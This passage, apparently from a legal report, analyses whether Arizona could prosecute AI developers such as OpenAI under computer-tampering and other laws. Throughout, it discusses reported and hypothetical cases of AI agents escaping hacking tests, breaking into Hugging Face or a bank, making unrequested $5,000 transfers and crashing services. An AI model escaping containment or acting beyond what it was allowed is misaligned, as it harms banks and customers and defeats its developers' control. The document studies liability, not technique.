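Far West's two managers made company policy, understood the danger and knew that their crews were going into the tanks. At OpenAI, the on-call staff who let a hacking test continue on 27 June were probably too junior to count as high managerial agents, and no public document identifies a senior person who knew about all the earlier warnings. Under federal law, prosecutors can sometimes add together what different employees knew. An appeals court approved this in 1987 when it upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for not reporting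 large cash withdrawals. This is harder under Arizona's statute, which requires that the directors or a high managerial agent themselves engaged in, authorised or tolerated the conduct.

A gross deviation would also be harder to prove. Far West had ignored detailed federal rules, and its jury could treat the safety standards as some evidence of recklessness. AI developers have far fewer binding rules on how to contain a test agent. Prosecutors could partly make up for this by showing that a company broke its own safety policy. The defence could call experts to say that other developers ran their tests in much the same way. Far West called experts to make a similar comparison with other sewage plants, but it still lost.

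Causation is less of an obstacle than it might seem. The Arizona Legislature's *13-203. Causal relationship between conduct and result; relationship to mental culpability* first requires that the result would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. If managers had not run the agent, it could not have crashed the bank's website. Courts also consider whether an intervening event was so abnormal that blaming the defendant would be unfair. A developer could argue that the agent's unexpected choices were such an event. Far West made a similar argument about its foreperson's decision to turn on the pumps, but the court rejected it because a mistake by someone with so little training was entirely foreseeable. It would also be hard to call an agent's escape abnormal after the summer of 2026.

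It would also matter little that the managers had been worried about a different victim. For crimes of recklessness, Arizona law still counts the actual result if it differs from the risked one only in whose property was affected. A manager who knew that an agent might knock out a software company's servers could not escape liability on the ground that it knocked out a bank's instead.

The defence would have a better argument about authority. Computer tampering requires the defendant to act without authority, and a developer is authorised to run tests on its own machines. To convict, a court would have to treat the agent's actions inside the bank as the company's, although nobody at the company chose them. Morris's case was different because he chose to send his worm into other people's computers.

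### Failing to perform a duty

A company can also commit an offence by failing to do something the law specifically requires. For an AI developer, that might mean failing to isolate a test or to switch off an agent after an alert. Prosecutors would have to identify the duty and prove both that the company broke it and that it had the mental state the crime requires. Far West argued that this basis for liability made it guilty merely for having an unsafe workplace. The appeals court replied that the trial judge had told the jury that breaking a safety rule did not by itself establish a crime.

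The duty can come from a statute outside the criminal code, from judge-made law or from a contract, as the court explained in an earlier Arizona case that Weisberg discussed. In that case, a woman who ran a boarding house hid a 98-year-old resident from health officials and left her with a 17-year-old girl. The resident starved to death, and the woman was guilty of manslaughter.

An AI developer has no obvious duty to a bank it has no dealings with. Duties in Arizona come from recognised relationships or from public policy, which judges find mainly in statutes. Far West owed its workers a safe workplace because it employed them. Arizona's courts do not assume that everyone who creates a risk owes a duty to everyone it might hurt. In *Quiroz v. ALCOA* (2018), the state's Supreme Court held that a company owed no duty to a worker's son who said he had developed cancer from asbestos on his father's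 clothes.

A contract would help prosecutors if it created a duty to act. A developer might have that duty if it sold a bank an internal agent and promised to keep it away from the payment system. An agreement to keep customers' agents out of a bank's website, like the one Amazon says it had with Perplexity, might also create one. Even then, a failure to act would fit the crime of recklessly causing an outage better than the crime of knowingly accessing a computer.

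### Charging executives

Prosecutors can charge the people who run a company as well as the company. Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-306. Criminal liability of an individual for conduct of an enterprise*, someone who commits or causes a crime on a company's behalf is as guilty as if she had acted for herself.

In a separate trial, a jury acquitted Far West's president, Brent Weidman, of manslaughter and aggravated assault but convicted him of two counts of negligent homicide and two of endangerment. Judge Weisberg (2010) upheld the convictions in *State v. Weidman*, a decision that does not set a precedent. Weidman received seven years' probation and had to pay a $50,000 fine and about $146,000 in restitution. He had helped devise the company's inadequate policy on entering tanks, and he had visited the site that morning.

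To convict an AI executive, prosecutors would have to show what she personally did and knew, because her job title would not be enough. A chief executive might never hear about a particular test. Someone who ran the testing programme, read the warnings and approved a restart would face much greater legal risk. No public evidence shows that any OpenAI executive knew an agent was in a bank.

A court can sometimes convict a senior officer who had the power to prevent a violation and did not, even without proof that the officer took part in it. vLex's *§ 5.1.2.6 Responsible-Corporate-Officer Liability* traces this doctrine to criminal cases under public-welfare statutes. In the best-known case, *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse. The doctrine would be a poor fit for Arizona's computer-tampering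 law because the relevant parts of that law require proof of a guilty state of mind, which the food law in *Park* did not.

### Who would be guilty at the Phoenix bank?

Connecting the company to the act would be fairly easy in the case of the agent that pays the $120 electricity bill, because logging in to websites is what the product does and senior managers approved it. If they also knew that a bank had told them to keep out, they might have the required knowledge. The main dispute would be over whether the customer's permission was enough.

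The crime of altering data requires knowledge, and nobody at the developer knew the agent would move $5,000 without being asked. Prosecutors might reply that managers knew it would occasionally make unrequested transfers. If it makes one in every 100,000 tasks, it will make about ten in a million. But a carmaker also knows that some of its cars will kill people, and courts do not ordinarily say that it knowingly kills them. Predicting a rate of errors looks more like awareness of a risk, and no part of the tampering law makes it a crime to alter data recklessly. The case would be stronger if the bank had reported a specific fault and managers had left the feature on.

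If the escaped agent crashed online banking for an hour but exposed no records, the developer's senior managers, and the company with them, might have committed a class 2 felony through recklessness. The public would probably consider it worse if the agent quietly copied every customer's records, but if nobody at the developer noticed, there may be no one to convict of computer tampering.

A thief who uses an AI agent to steal is guilty because the agent is his tool. He would still be guilty if it emptied the wrong customer's account, since Arizona's rule on unintended victims also applies to crimes that require intent. The developer is harder to prosecute. The Arizona Legislature's *13-301. Definition of accomplice* includes someone who provides another person with the "means or opportunity" to commit a crime, which could describe an AI company. But the provider must intend to promote or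 facilitate the offence, and knowing that some of a product's millions of users are thieves is not the same as intending to help them.

If prosecutors did find that intent, they would not have to catch the thief first. The Arizona Legislature's *13-304. Nondefenses to criminal liability based upon conduct of another* rules out the defence that the other person has not been prosecuted or convicted.

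Section 13-303 also contains a rule that might apply to a developer who lacked that intent. When a crime involves causing a result, someone who aids another person's conduct can be guilty if she has the mental state the crime requires for that result, which for an outage is recklessness. If the thief's agent crashed the bank's systems, a prosecutor could use this rule against the developer, but the developer could fairly reply that selling a general-purpose product to the public is not aiding one buyer's attack.

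### How scholars would close the gap

The legal scholars Abbott and Sarch anticipated the problem of the escaped agent in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which uses the term "Hard AI Crimes" for cases in which a machine does something criminal and no identifiable person is culpable. It begins with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that artists gave $100 in bitcoin a week to spend in an online market. The program bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police seized the purchases and the program's equipment. That was an easy case, because prosecutors could have pursued the people who supplied the money and displayed the goods. It would have been harder if the program's makers had told it to buy supplies for student rooms and it had classed drugs as supplies on its own.

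In *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles*, Hallevy proposes a direct liability model, under which courts could convict the AI itself. He argues that criminal law's current definitions allow this, since corporations are not human either and courts convict them when they meet all the elements of an offence. Arizona's definitions of an act and a person make convicting an AI very difficult. The analogy also doesn't fit Far West's conviction, in which the court could examine what two human managers had known.

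Abbott and Sarch reject punishing an AI itself, though they accept that doing so, perhaps by deleting it, might deter the companies that stood to profit from it and give victims some satisfaction. A legislature could also avoid the problem of mental states by creating strict-liability crimes for machines. But Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI would require radical legal changes and might suggest that AI has rights as well as responsibilities. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, possibly with broader civil liability.

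Hallevy's second model, "natural probable consequence", is closer to such a change. It would hold programmers or users responsible for an offence they did not intend but should have foreseen. Arizona has a similar rule for accomplices, who can be guilty of a further crime that was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the one they helped with. But Arizona's rule requires a first crime and another person who commits it, and neither is present when a developer runs an authorised hacking test.

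In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argued that the law should sometimes treat an algorithm as part of the mind of the corporation that uses it. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), he proposed treating an algorithm's actions as the corporation's own when the corporation controls the algorithm and benefits from it. His approach would answer the argument that replacing an engineer with software removes the crime. But it would be harsh on a company whose agent did something that no careful person could have prevented, and the control test would be hard to apply to an agent that has escaped. Arizona's legislature has not adopted his approach.

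*AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (Sachoulidou, 2024) describes a continuing debate over whether criminal law can attribute offences to non-human agents. *Personhood, Crimes and Criminal Liability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Schultz, 2025) identifies thirteen areas in which AI creates new crimes or changes old ones, including cyberattacks and automated fraud, and argues that autonomous systems challenge rules based on human intent and voluntary action. Arizona could address part of the problem by making it a crime for a company to recklessly let an agent enter someone else's computer. Such a law would apply only to future conduct, because the US Constitution forbids states to punish people for acts that were not crimes at the time.

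## Can Arizona prosecute companies based elsewhere?

Arizona can prosecute a company from another state if part of the crime, or its result, happened in Arizona. Mayes's office can bring a computer-tampering case itself, and the federal government's campaign against state AI laws probably does not extend to such a case. Being based in San Francisco therefore does not by itself shield OpenAI from prosecution, but the location of the bank's computers could matter a good deal.

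### What has to happen in Arizona

The Arizona Legislature's *13-108. Territorial applicability* gives the state jurisdiction over an offence if conduct constituting any element of it, or a result of that conduct, occurs in Arizona. An element is something prosecutors must prove to get a conviction. In *State v. Willoughby* (1995), the Arizona Supreme Court let the state try a man for murdering his wife in Mexico because he had planned the killing in Arizona, and premeditation is an element of first-degree murder. The court also required prosecutors to prove jurisdiction beyond a reasonable doubt when the defendant disputes the facts behind it.

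Suppose a developer in San Francisco runs an agent on a server in Oregon, and the agent gets into the account of a customer in Phoenix. If the bank keeps its computers in Arizona, the agent has entered a computer there, so the state has jurisdiction. But a national bank may well keep a Phoenix customer's records in another state, such as Virginia.

| What the agent does | Bank's computers in Arizona | Bank's computers in Virginia |
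|---|---|---|
| Copies the customer's records | Arizona has jurisdiction | Doubtful, because the access happened in Virginia |
| Moves $5,000 without being asked | Arizona has jurisdiction | Arguable, because the data changed in Virginia but the customer's money is affected in Phoenix |
| Crashes online banking | Arizona has jurisdiction | Arizona probably has jurisdiction, because customers in Phoenix lose the service |

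The outage is the easiest of the Virginia cases because denying service to an authorised user is part of the crime, and the user is in Phoenix when she loses service. The computer-tampering law supports this reading by allowing a trial in any county where an authorised user lost service. However, that provision only determines which Arizona county can hold the trial and does not extend the state's jurisdiction.

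Jurisdiction is harder to establish for copying records. The crime of knowingly accessing a computer is complete once the access happens, whether or not it harms anyone. Prosecutors could argue that the customer's loss of privacy in Phoenix is a "result" of the access. The defence would answer that "result" means one the crime requires, and this crime requires none. The customer may also have typed her instructions in Phoenix, but her conduct would count against the developer only if the developer were legally accountable for it.

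Section 13-108 also covers a failure to perform a duty that Arizona law imposes, wherever the defendant was at the time. It could therefore apply to a developer based elsewhere that failed to switch off an agent, but only if prosecutors could show that Arizona law required the developer to do so.

The US Constitution limits a state's power to prosecute acts committed elsewhere. In *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone for such acts if they were intended to cause harm in the state and did. A developer whose agent escaped could reply that it never intended to affect anyone in Arizona. That argument is serious if the only link to the state is a customer who lives there, but weaker if the agent entered a computer in Phoenix, because part of the alleged crime then took place in Arizona.

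A court can summon a company, but bringing an executive to Arizona could be difficult. California's extradition law lets the governor hand over someone who acted in California and was never in the other state, but only if the act *intentionally* resulted in a crime there. An executive accused of recklessly approving a test in San Francisco could argue that the law does not cover her. Arizona police could still arrest her if she travelled to the state.

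### Mayes's power to bring charges

Under the Arizona Legislature's *11-532. Powers and duties; definition*, county attorneys conduct "all prosecutions for public offenses" in their counties' courts. The attorney general's criminal powers are narrower and come from several statutes.

The broadest statute is the Arizona Legislature's *41-193. Department of law; composition; powers and duties*. It requires the attorney general's department to handle state-court proceedings in which Arizona has an interest, if the governor directs it or the attorney general thinks it necessary. It also lets the department supervise county attorneys and help them with their cases. Because Arizona is a party to every state prosecution, the statute, read alone, could let Attorney General Mayes prosecute any state offence. But the legislature has listed the offences she may take to the state grand jury, and that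 list would have little purpose if her power were unlimited.

Mayes does not need the broad reading for computer tampering. The Arizona Legislature's *21-422. Powers and duties* lets the state grand jury indict for any violation of chapter 23 of the criminal code, which includes computer tampering, according to vLex's *Chapter 23. Organized Crime, Fraud and Terrorism*. She can also start the case with a complaint instead of using the grand jury, under the Arizona Legislature's *21-427. Attendance of prosecuting attorney; prosecution of indictments; issuance of subpoenas*.

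For other charges, her power depends on the crime:

- **Fraudulent schemes and money laundering.** These are also in chapter 23, so the state grand jury can hear them.
- **Theft and other fraud.** The state grand jury can hear these if, for example, the crime occurred in more than one county or affected residents of another county. An agent that took money from customers across Arizona would easily qualify.
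- **Criminal damage.** This belongs to a different chapter. Mayes could take it on if a county attorney referred it in writing and she accepted in writing. She might also argue that it was connected with "the operation of banks", which section 21-422 covers, though the legislature was probably thinking of crimes in how people run banks.

The county attorney in Phoenix could bring a separate case, because section 21-422 leaves county prosecutors' powers intact. Justia's *21-426. Duty of the attorney general to advise county attorney of investigations* (2023) requires Mayes to tell the county attorney in any affected county what a state grand jury is investigating, unless doing so would probably create a conflict of interest. So if a state grand jury is looking at Phoenix banks, at least one other elected prosecutor probably knows.

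A case against an AI developer would still be unusual for the Attorney General's staff. In a recruitment notice, the Arizona Attorney General's Office (2026) describes criminal sections that handle white-collar fraud, identity theft, drug cartels, public corruption and health-care fraud. The notice lists internet crimes against children but not hacking. The fraud prosecutors have experience with banks but would probably need outside experts to interpret an agent's records.

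### The federal computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers much of the same conduct as Arizona's law. It protects computers that banks use anywhere in the country, so federal prosecutors would not have to argue about whether the crime happened in Phoenix or Virginia. But only federal prosecutors can bring charges under it, so Mayes has to use state law.

Lawyers disagree about whether the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) fits what happened in July. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face break-in would read like an indictment with a confession in it if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, who used to run the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, as saying,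 "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today."

Bailey's argument is stronger under current law. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Ohm's substitution depends on someone having known those facts, and prosecutors would have to find that person.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told CyberScoop that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know its agents were capable of it. He thinks that after several more incidents, another intrusion is at least "knowing". He makes a persuasive case that companies are aware of the general danger, but that awareness is closer to recklessness than to knowledge.

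This difference could give Arizona a case that federal prosecutors lack. The federal crime of recklessly damaging a computer requires intentional access without authorisation. Arizona's crime of disrupting a service requires the defendant to act without authority, but the disruption itself need only be reckless. If an escaped agent crashed a bank's website, state prosecutors would have a somewhat better chance than federal prosecutors of showing that the facts amount to a crime. If the agent copied records instead, both would face much the same problem.

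### Is there a federal investigation?

No federal agency is publicly known to have opened a criminal investigation into AI agents in banks. Whether one is investigating the July break-in is a little less clear. Hugging Face told law enforcement about it, and people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the FBI knew before OpenAI had noticed what its agents were doing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment that month. The FBI ordinarily does not confirm or deny investigations, so its refusal is almost no evidence of whether one exists.

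After OpenAI admitted responsibility, The Record reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Withdrawing it would not necessarily end a federal case, because prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. But a victim who believes OpenAI meant no harm would be a less useful witness for prosecutors.

The Senate has been more open about its interest. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 10 September that OpenAI faced a Republican-led Senate investigation into the break-in. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote that Americans "deserve to know the details of what went on". Senators can demand documents and question witnesses, but they cannot charge anyone. If they published OpenAI's internal records, Mayes's staff could read them.

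No federal official appears to have responded publicly to Arizona's announcement by early December 2026, and the Reuters story in Claims Journal mentions no federal role in the investigation.

### Two prosecutions at once

A federal investigation would not require Mayes to end hers. Under the US Constitution, a state and the federal government can each prosecute the same person for the same act, because each is enforcing its own laws. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Gamble v. United States* (2019), in which Alabama and then the federal government convicted a man of illegally possessing the same gun.

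The practical limits are greater than the constitutional ones. A state court generally cannot force FBI agents to testify or hand over any evidence they hold about a break-in. Federal prosecutors can ask a judge for permission to share grand jury material that shows a state crime, but they do not have to. Mayes could still seek records from the banks and OpenAI.

An Arizona prosecution that finished first, even one that ended in acquittal, could make a federal one less likely. Under a long-standing Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors usually do not bring a second case over the same acts unless the first left a substantial federal interest unsatisfied. The two governments often avoid this problem by agreeing on which of them will take a case.

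### The federal campaign against state AI laws

President Trump's administration wants fewer state laws on AI. The usual legal way to block state laws is pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states for ten years from enforcing many of their AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill.

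Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that required the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The task force may argue, for example, that a law unconstitutionally regulates commerce between states or conflicts with existing federal rules. The order also required the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and allowed it to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

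The department set up the task force in January 2026. In April it joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenging a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. Colorado had written the law specifically for AI, and the executive order had criticised it by name.

An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. The administration has to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or valid federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a new law. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a general law overriding state AI laws. No court is publicly known to have ruled that federal AI policy bars a state from prosecuting an AI developer under an ordinary criminal law.

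### Does a hacking law count as an AI law?

Arizona's computer-tampering law does not mention AI. It applies to anyone who breaks into a computer, whether with a stolen password, a worm or an AI agent. It is very different from a law that regulates how developers test their models or what they publish about them.

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override burdensome state AI laws but let states keep enforcing general laws, including fraud laws, against AI developers. The version of the ten-year ban that the House of Representatives passed in 2025 also made an exception for laws with criminal penalties. If those proposals are a fair guide, Mayes could still charge a company with computer tampering even under a federal law overriding state AI laws.

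Supreme Court precedent helps her too. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court let Kansas use its identity-theft laws against people who had put other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms to get jobs. The defendants argued that federal immigration law left such cases to the federal government. The Court replied that overlap between state and federal criminal law is not enough for pre-emption.

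AI developers could still argue that a prosecution would in effect regulate AI testing, whatever the statute is called. To convict a company of recklessly running a test, a jury would have to decide which precautions were good enough. Developers everywhere would then adjust their tests to satisfy Arizona, even though the state had written no rule about testing. The White House recommendations give this argument some support, since they would bar states from regulating AI development and from punishing developers for what other people do with their models.

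In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down most of the challenged parts of Arizona's immigration law. These included a new state crime of failing to carry federal registration papers, which the Court rejected because Congress had already created a complete system for registering foreigners. Congress has created no comparable system for testing AI agents, so a developer could not successfully make the same argument today.

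The proposed protection for developers would also apply unevenly. A developer could argue that Arizona was punishing it for another person's crime if a thief used its agent to rob a Phoenix bank, but not if the agent escaped from the developer's own test, because no other person was involved. A case where a customer started a task and the agent moved $5,000 without being asked would fall somewhere in between.

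If Mayes charged OpenAI, the company would probably have to raise pre-emption in the Arizona court first. Under *Younger v. Harris* (1971), federal courts usually refuse to interrupt a state prosecution that has begun. The Justice Department might have more freedom to sue Arizona, but it would still have to identify a federal law that the prosecution violated.

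## Criminal charges compared with civil suits and regulation

If Mayes could prove that OpenAI committed a felony against an Arizona bank, the usual maximum fine would equal about ten minutes of the company's revenue. The main advantages of prosecution are that it can send individuals to prison and formally condemn what the company did. But civil suits can cost a company far more, and states can usually win them with less proof.

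### Arizona's maximum fine

Under Arizona's *13-803. Fines against enterprises*, a court can fine a company up to $1 million for a felony. The judge starts at $500,000, the middle of the range, and can raise or lower the fine based on factors such as the company's income, the harm, any profit from the crime and the role of its directors.

The Arizona Legislature's *13-823. Dangerous and repeat enterprise offenders; fines* raises the limit on fines to $5 million in some cases, such as when the conduct was "malicious or wanton" or violated a court order. The statute lets a judge decide whether the conduct qualifies on the balance of the evidence. But prosecutors would probably have to prove this to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Southern Union v. United States* (2012) that facts that raise a criminal fine above its normal maximum need that proof.

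OpenAI is a private company and does not publish full accounts. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to anonymous Wall Street Journal sources cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). At that rate, the company takes in $1 million every ten and a half minutes and $5 million in under an hour. The measure is informal. Companies usually calculate it by extending revenue from a recent period to a full year, but OpenAI would not explain its method. If the true figure were half as large, $1 million would still be about 21 minutes of revenue.

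Prosecutors can charge more than one felony. If an agent got into 500 customers' accounts and the court treated each entry as a separate crime, the maximum fine would be $500 million. The defence would argue that one run of an agent was one crime, and the judge could choose a much lower fine. A convicted company would also have to repay its victims for their economic losses.

A civil case can still cost a company more than a criminal one, and it doesn't require a conviction. A hundred wilful violations of Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act, at up to $10,000 each, could match the fine for a felony. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

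### What the Camp Fire prosecution achieved

The prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, is a useful comparison because it involved a dangerous system, a company that had seen warnings and no individual whom prosecutors could blame. On 8 November 2018, a worn hook on a PG&E transmission tower broke and started the Camp Fire, which nearly destroyed the town of Paradise. In June 2020, the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, which required criminal negligence, and one count of unlawfully causing a fire, which required recklessness.

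The district attorney of Butte County explained the charges in a report that The Utility Reform Network (2020), a consumer group, attached to a filing with California's utility regulator. The report relies heavily on PG&E's own documents. In 1987, the company's laboratory found grooves worn into similar hooks and the plates that held them. Less than five months before the fire, the laboratory estimated that plates on another line would last 97 to 100 years. The hook that broke was at least 97 years old, but PG&E did not order inspections of its oldest hooks. Prosecutors could also cite a state law that required utilities to run their lines in a way that minimised the risk of catastrophic wildfire.

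An Arizona prosecutor would want evidence like that laboratory report, showing that the company knew of a fault in a system and kept running it. The closest public equivalent is the June alert that OpenAI's staff traced to a hacking test, but there is no sign that the alert reached senior managers.

The district attorney decided that there was too little evidence to charge individuals at PG&E. Scores of employees could have seen the wear on the hooks over about 50 years, but none had recorded it. Committees made many of the decisions, and each of two maintenance divisions assumed the other was looking after the hooks. Instead, the district attorney attributed the knowledge to the corporation as a whole. This would be harder in Arizona, where a company's guilt of a felony usually depends on its directors or senior managers.

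PG&E's chief executive, Bill Johnson, looked at photographs of the people killed in the Camp Fire as he pleaded guilty on the company's behalf, according to KQED's *As PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Deaths in Camp Fire*. He pleaded guilty 84 times while victims' relatives watched on YouTube, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported in *PG&E pleads guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter in Camp Fire case* (2020). Civil settlements seldom include anything like this. But Johnson was not in charge when the company committed the crimes. He had joined PG&E about six months after the fire and was about to leave when he entered the plea.

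The basic fines added up to $890,000, and additional penalties brought the total to about $3.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (2020). PG&E also paid $500,000 towards the cost of the investigation. Almost all the money came from outside the criminal case. PG&E agreed in bankruptcy to settlements of $25.5 billion over this fire and others, including $13.5 billion for victims, and California's utility regulator imposed a penalty of nearly $2 billion.

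The Camp Fire also suggests that criminal convictions may not deter companies. PG&E was on federal probation at the time because a jury had convicted it of several felonies after its gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno in 2010 and killed eight people. According to the district attorney, those convictions "changed nothing on the electric transmission side".

Probation gave a federal judge continuing power over PG&E. He ordered better inspections and record-keeping, and PG&E said it had spent more than $1 billion trimming trees near its lines under his orders. An Arizona judge might use probation to require outside checks on an AI developer's test environments, which would probably improve safety more than a $1 million fine. But PG&E told the Butte County prosecutors that it would refuse probation in their case, so a fine was the only punishment left.

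### The case for prosecuting

The best reason to prosecute is that managers would have to serve any prison sentence themselves. A manager deciding whether to restart a dangerous test may care little about a fine that shareholders will pay, but much more about a class 2 felony with a standard term of five years. But large organisations can divide a decision among so many people that nobody is clearly guilty, as the Camp Fire shows. The threat of prosecution may also drive careful people out of safety jobs, because those who read the warnings are the easiest to prosecute for ignoring them.

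Criminal investigators can also get evidence that a company might not hand over in a civil case. With a search warrant, they can copy records without notice, before anyone can delete them. In civil discovery, the company searches its own files and decides what is relevant, subject to a judge's orders, though the court can penalise it for withholding evidence. California's attorney general complained that OpenAI held back details when he subpoenaed it, but he still obtained its count of loss-of-control incidents without criminal powers.

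Criminal investigations can also keep useful information from the public. In May 2019, California's fire agency announced that PG&E's lines had started the Camp Fire, but it withheld its full report while the district attorney investigated, according to KQED's *Cal Fire's Official Finding*. The district attorney published his own summary about a year later, in June 2020. If an agent did get into an Arizona bank, other banks would want the technical details much sooner.

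A conviction could affect later civil suits and regulatory decisions. Under section 13-807 of the Arizona Revised Statutes, a convicted defendant cannot deny the essential facts of the crime when the victim or the state later sues, so a bank could use a conviction of OpenAI to recover its losses. Regulators may also consider a conviction, although they do not have to act on it. The Utility Reform Network cited PG&E's guilty pleas when it opposed a safety certificate that would help the company recover wildfire costs from customers, but the regulator issued the certificate in January 2021.

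### The case against prosecuting

The most obvious difficulty with criminal charges is that prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A bank's records may show that a program moved $5,000 but not who asked it to, and a jury that thinks the developer was probably responsible still has to acquit. The high standard also gives a conviction its weight. An acquittal would not prevent a civil suit over the same events, because the plaintiff would face a lower standard of proof.

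Developers can also fairly argue that the law is unclear. Courts have not settled whether a customer's permission is enough when the bank objects, and a criminal trial is a harsh way to settle the question. This argument against criminal charges is strong for ordinary bill payments but weak if an agent escaped from a test and used a stolen password, because no developer could have thought that was lawful.

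Prosecution may make companies less willing to report incidents, and Arizona's sentencing rules do little to counter this. The Arizona Legislature's *13-822. Effective programs to prevent and detect violations of law; fines* takes 25% off a company's fine if it had an effective compliance programme and reported the offence to the authorities within 72 hours of learning about it. On a $1 million fine, the discount would be $250,000, which is less than OpenAI's revenue for three minutes.

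Few companies convicted of a felony could get the discount, because it is unavailable if a senior manager took part in the crime, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it, and Arizona usually needs a guilty senior manager to convict the company. The US Justice Department goes much further. It generally declines to prosecute a company that promptly reports its own crime, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Mayes could adopt a similar policy for AI incidents, which would answer much of this objection without protecting companies that hide what happened.

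The last objection applies even if Mayes never brings charges. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, and Forlini reports that it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. An open criminal investigation may worry investors, and without charges the company has no trial at which to clear its name. Mayes has not named the other companies under investigation, so suspicion could fall on any AI developer.

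There is no public evidence that the investigation has hurt OpenAI so far. Forlini links the company's stalled revenue growth to a poorly received model and describes strong competition, without mentioning Arizona. The public also has a legitimate interest in knowing about a possible danger to bank accounts, but the announcement gave customers almost no information they could use to protect themselves. Mayes could reduce the unfairness by saying what kind of conduct her office is examining and by announcing the result if she closes the case, as her office did with its investigation of Governor Hobbs.

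### What civil plaintiffs have to prove

Civil plaintiffs face a lower standard of proof than prosecutors, but what they must prove and the remedies they can get depend on the type of claim.

| Type of case | Who brings it | What they must prove | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | State | Every element of the crime, including the mental state, beyond a reasonable doubt | Fines, probation and repayment of losses; prison for individuals |
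| Consumer fraud | State | The company deceived people in connection with a sale | An end to the practice, refunds and civil penalties |
| Public nuisance | Usually the state | The company unreasonably interferes with public safety or property | An end to the conduct and removal of the danger |
| Negligence | Bank or customer | The company owed a duty of care, broke it and caused a loss | Compensation |
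| Strict liability | Bank or customer | A defective product or abnormally dangerous activity caused the harm | Compensation |

Consumer fraud is the easiest of these for Mayes to use, and she is already suing OpenAI for it. Under Arizona's law, a violation is wilful if the company knew, or merely should have known, that its conduct was of the kind the law forbids. Fortune reports that the states' October suits also accused OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked into other companies. A consumer-fraud case could punish OpenAI for exaggerating the safety of its tests, but it would be an awkward way to compensate a bank that had never bought anything from OpenAI.

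A nuisance suit like California's works better against a continuing danger, because a judge could order a developer to isolate its tests or stop them. But it would be hard to persuade an Arizona court that unsafe AI testing is a public nuisance.

A customer whose agent moved $5,000 when she had asked it only to count the money would most naturally sue for negligence. She has a relationship with the developer, although its terms of service may limit what she can recover. A bank attacked by an escaped agent may have no such relationship, which would make a duty of care harder to establish in Arizona.

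Under strict liability, a plaintiff would not have to prove carelessness, but existing doctrines fit these cases badly. Product liability mainly covers physical injury and damage to property other than the product itself, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. It also generally applies to products that are sold, and a research model that escapes from a laboratory was never on sale. A bank could argue that hacking tests are like blasting with explosives, for which a company can be liable however careful it was, but a court would have to extend that rule to software.

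### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California civil suits, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316), took effect on 1 January 2026.

Lawmakers were concerned about systems whose behaviour even their developers cannot predict. Courts may struggle to apply ideas like foreseeability and blame in such cases, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Labour unions supported the bill, while the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

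Under the law, a developer whose agent moves a customer's savings cannot avoid responsibility by saying the agent did it. But it can present evidence that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, for example by showing that it tested the agent carefully and had no reason to expect the transfer. The customer still has to prove negligence or some other claim. Because the law also covers people who use AI, it could prevent a bank from blaming its own internal agent when a customer sues.

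AB 316 would not help Mayes convict anyone, because it applies only to civil actions (California State Assembly, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments*, 2025) and only where California law governs the case. A similar rule for criminal trials would do little by itself, because prosecutors would still have to prove a mental state.

### Reporting duties

A reporting law can require a company to disclose an incident before anyone has decided who was at fault. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

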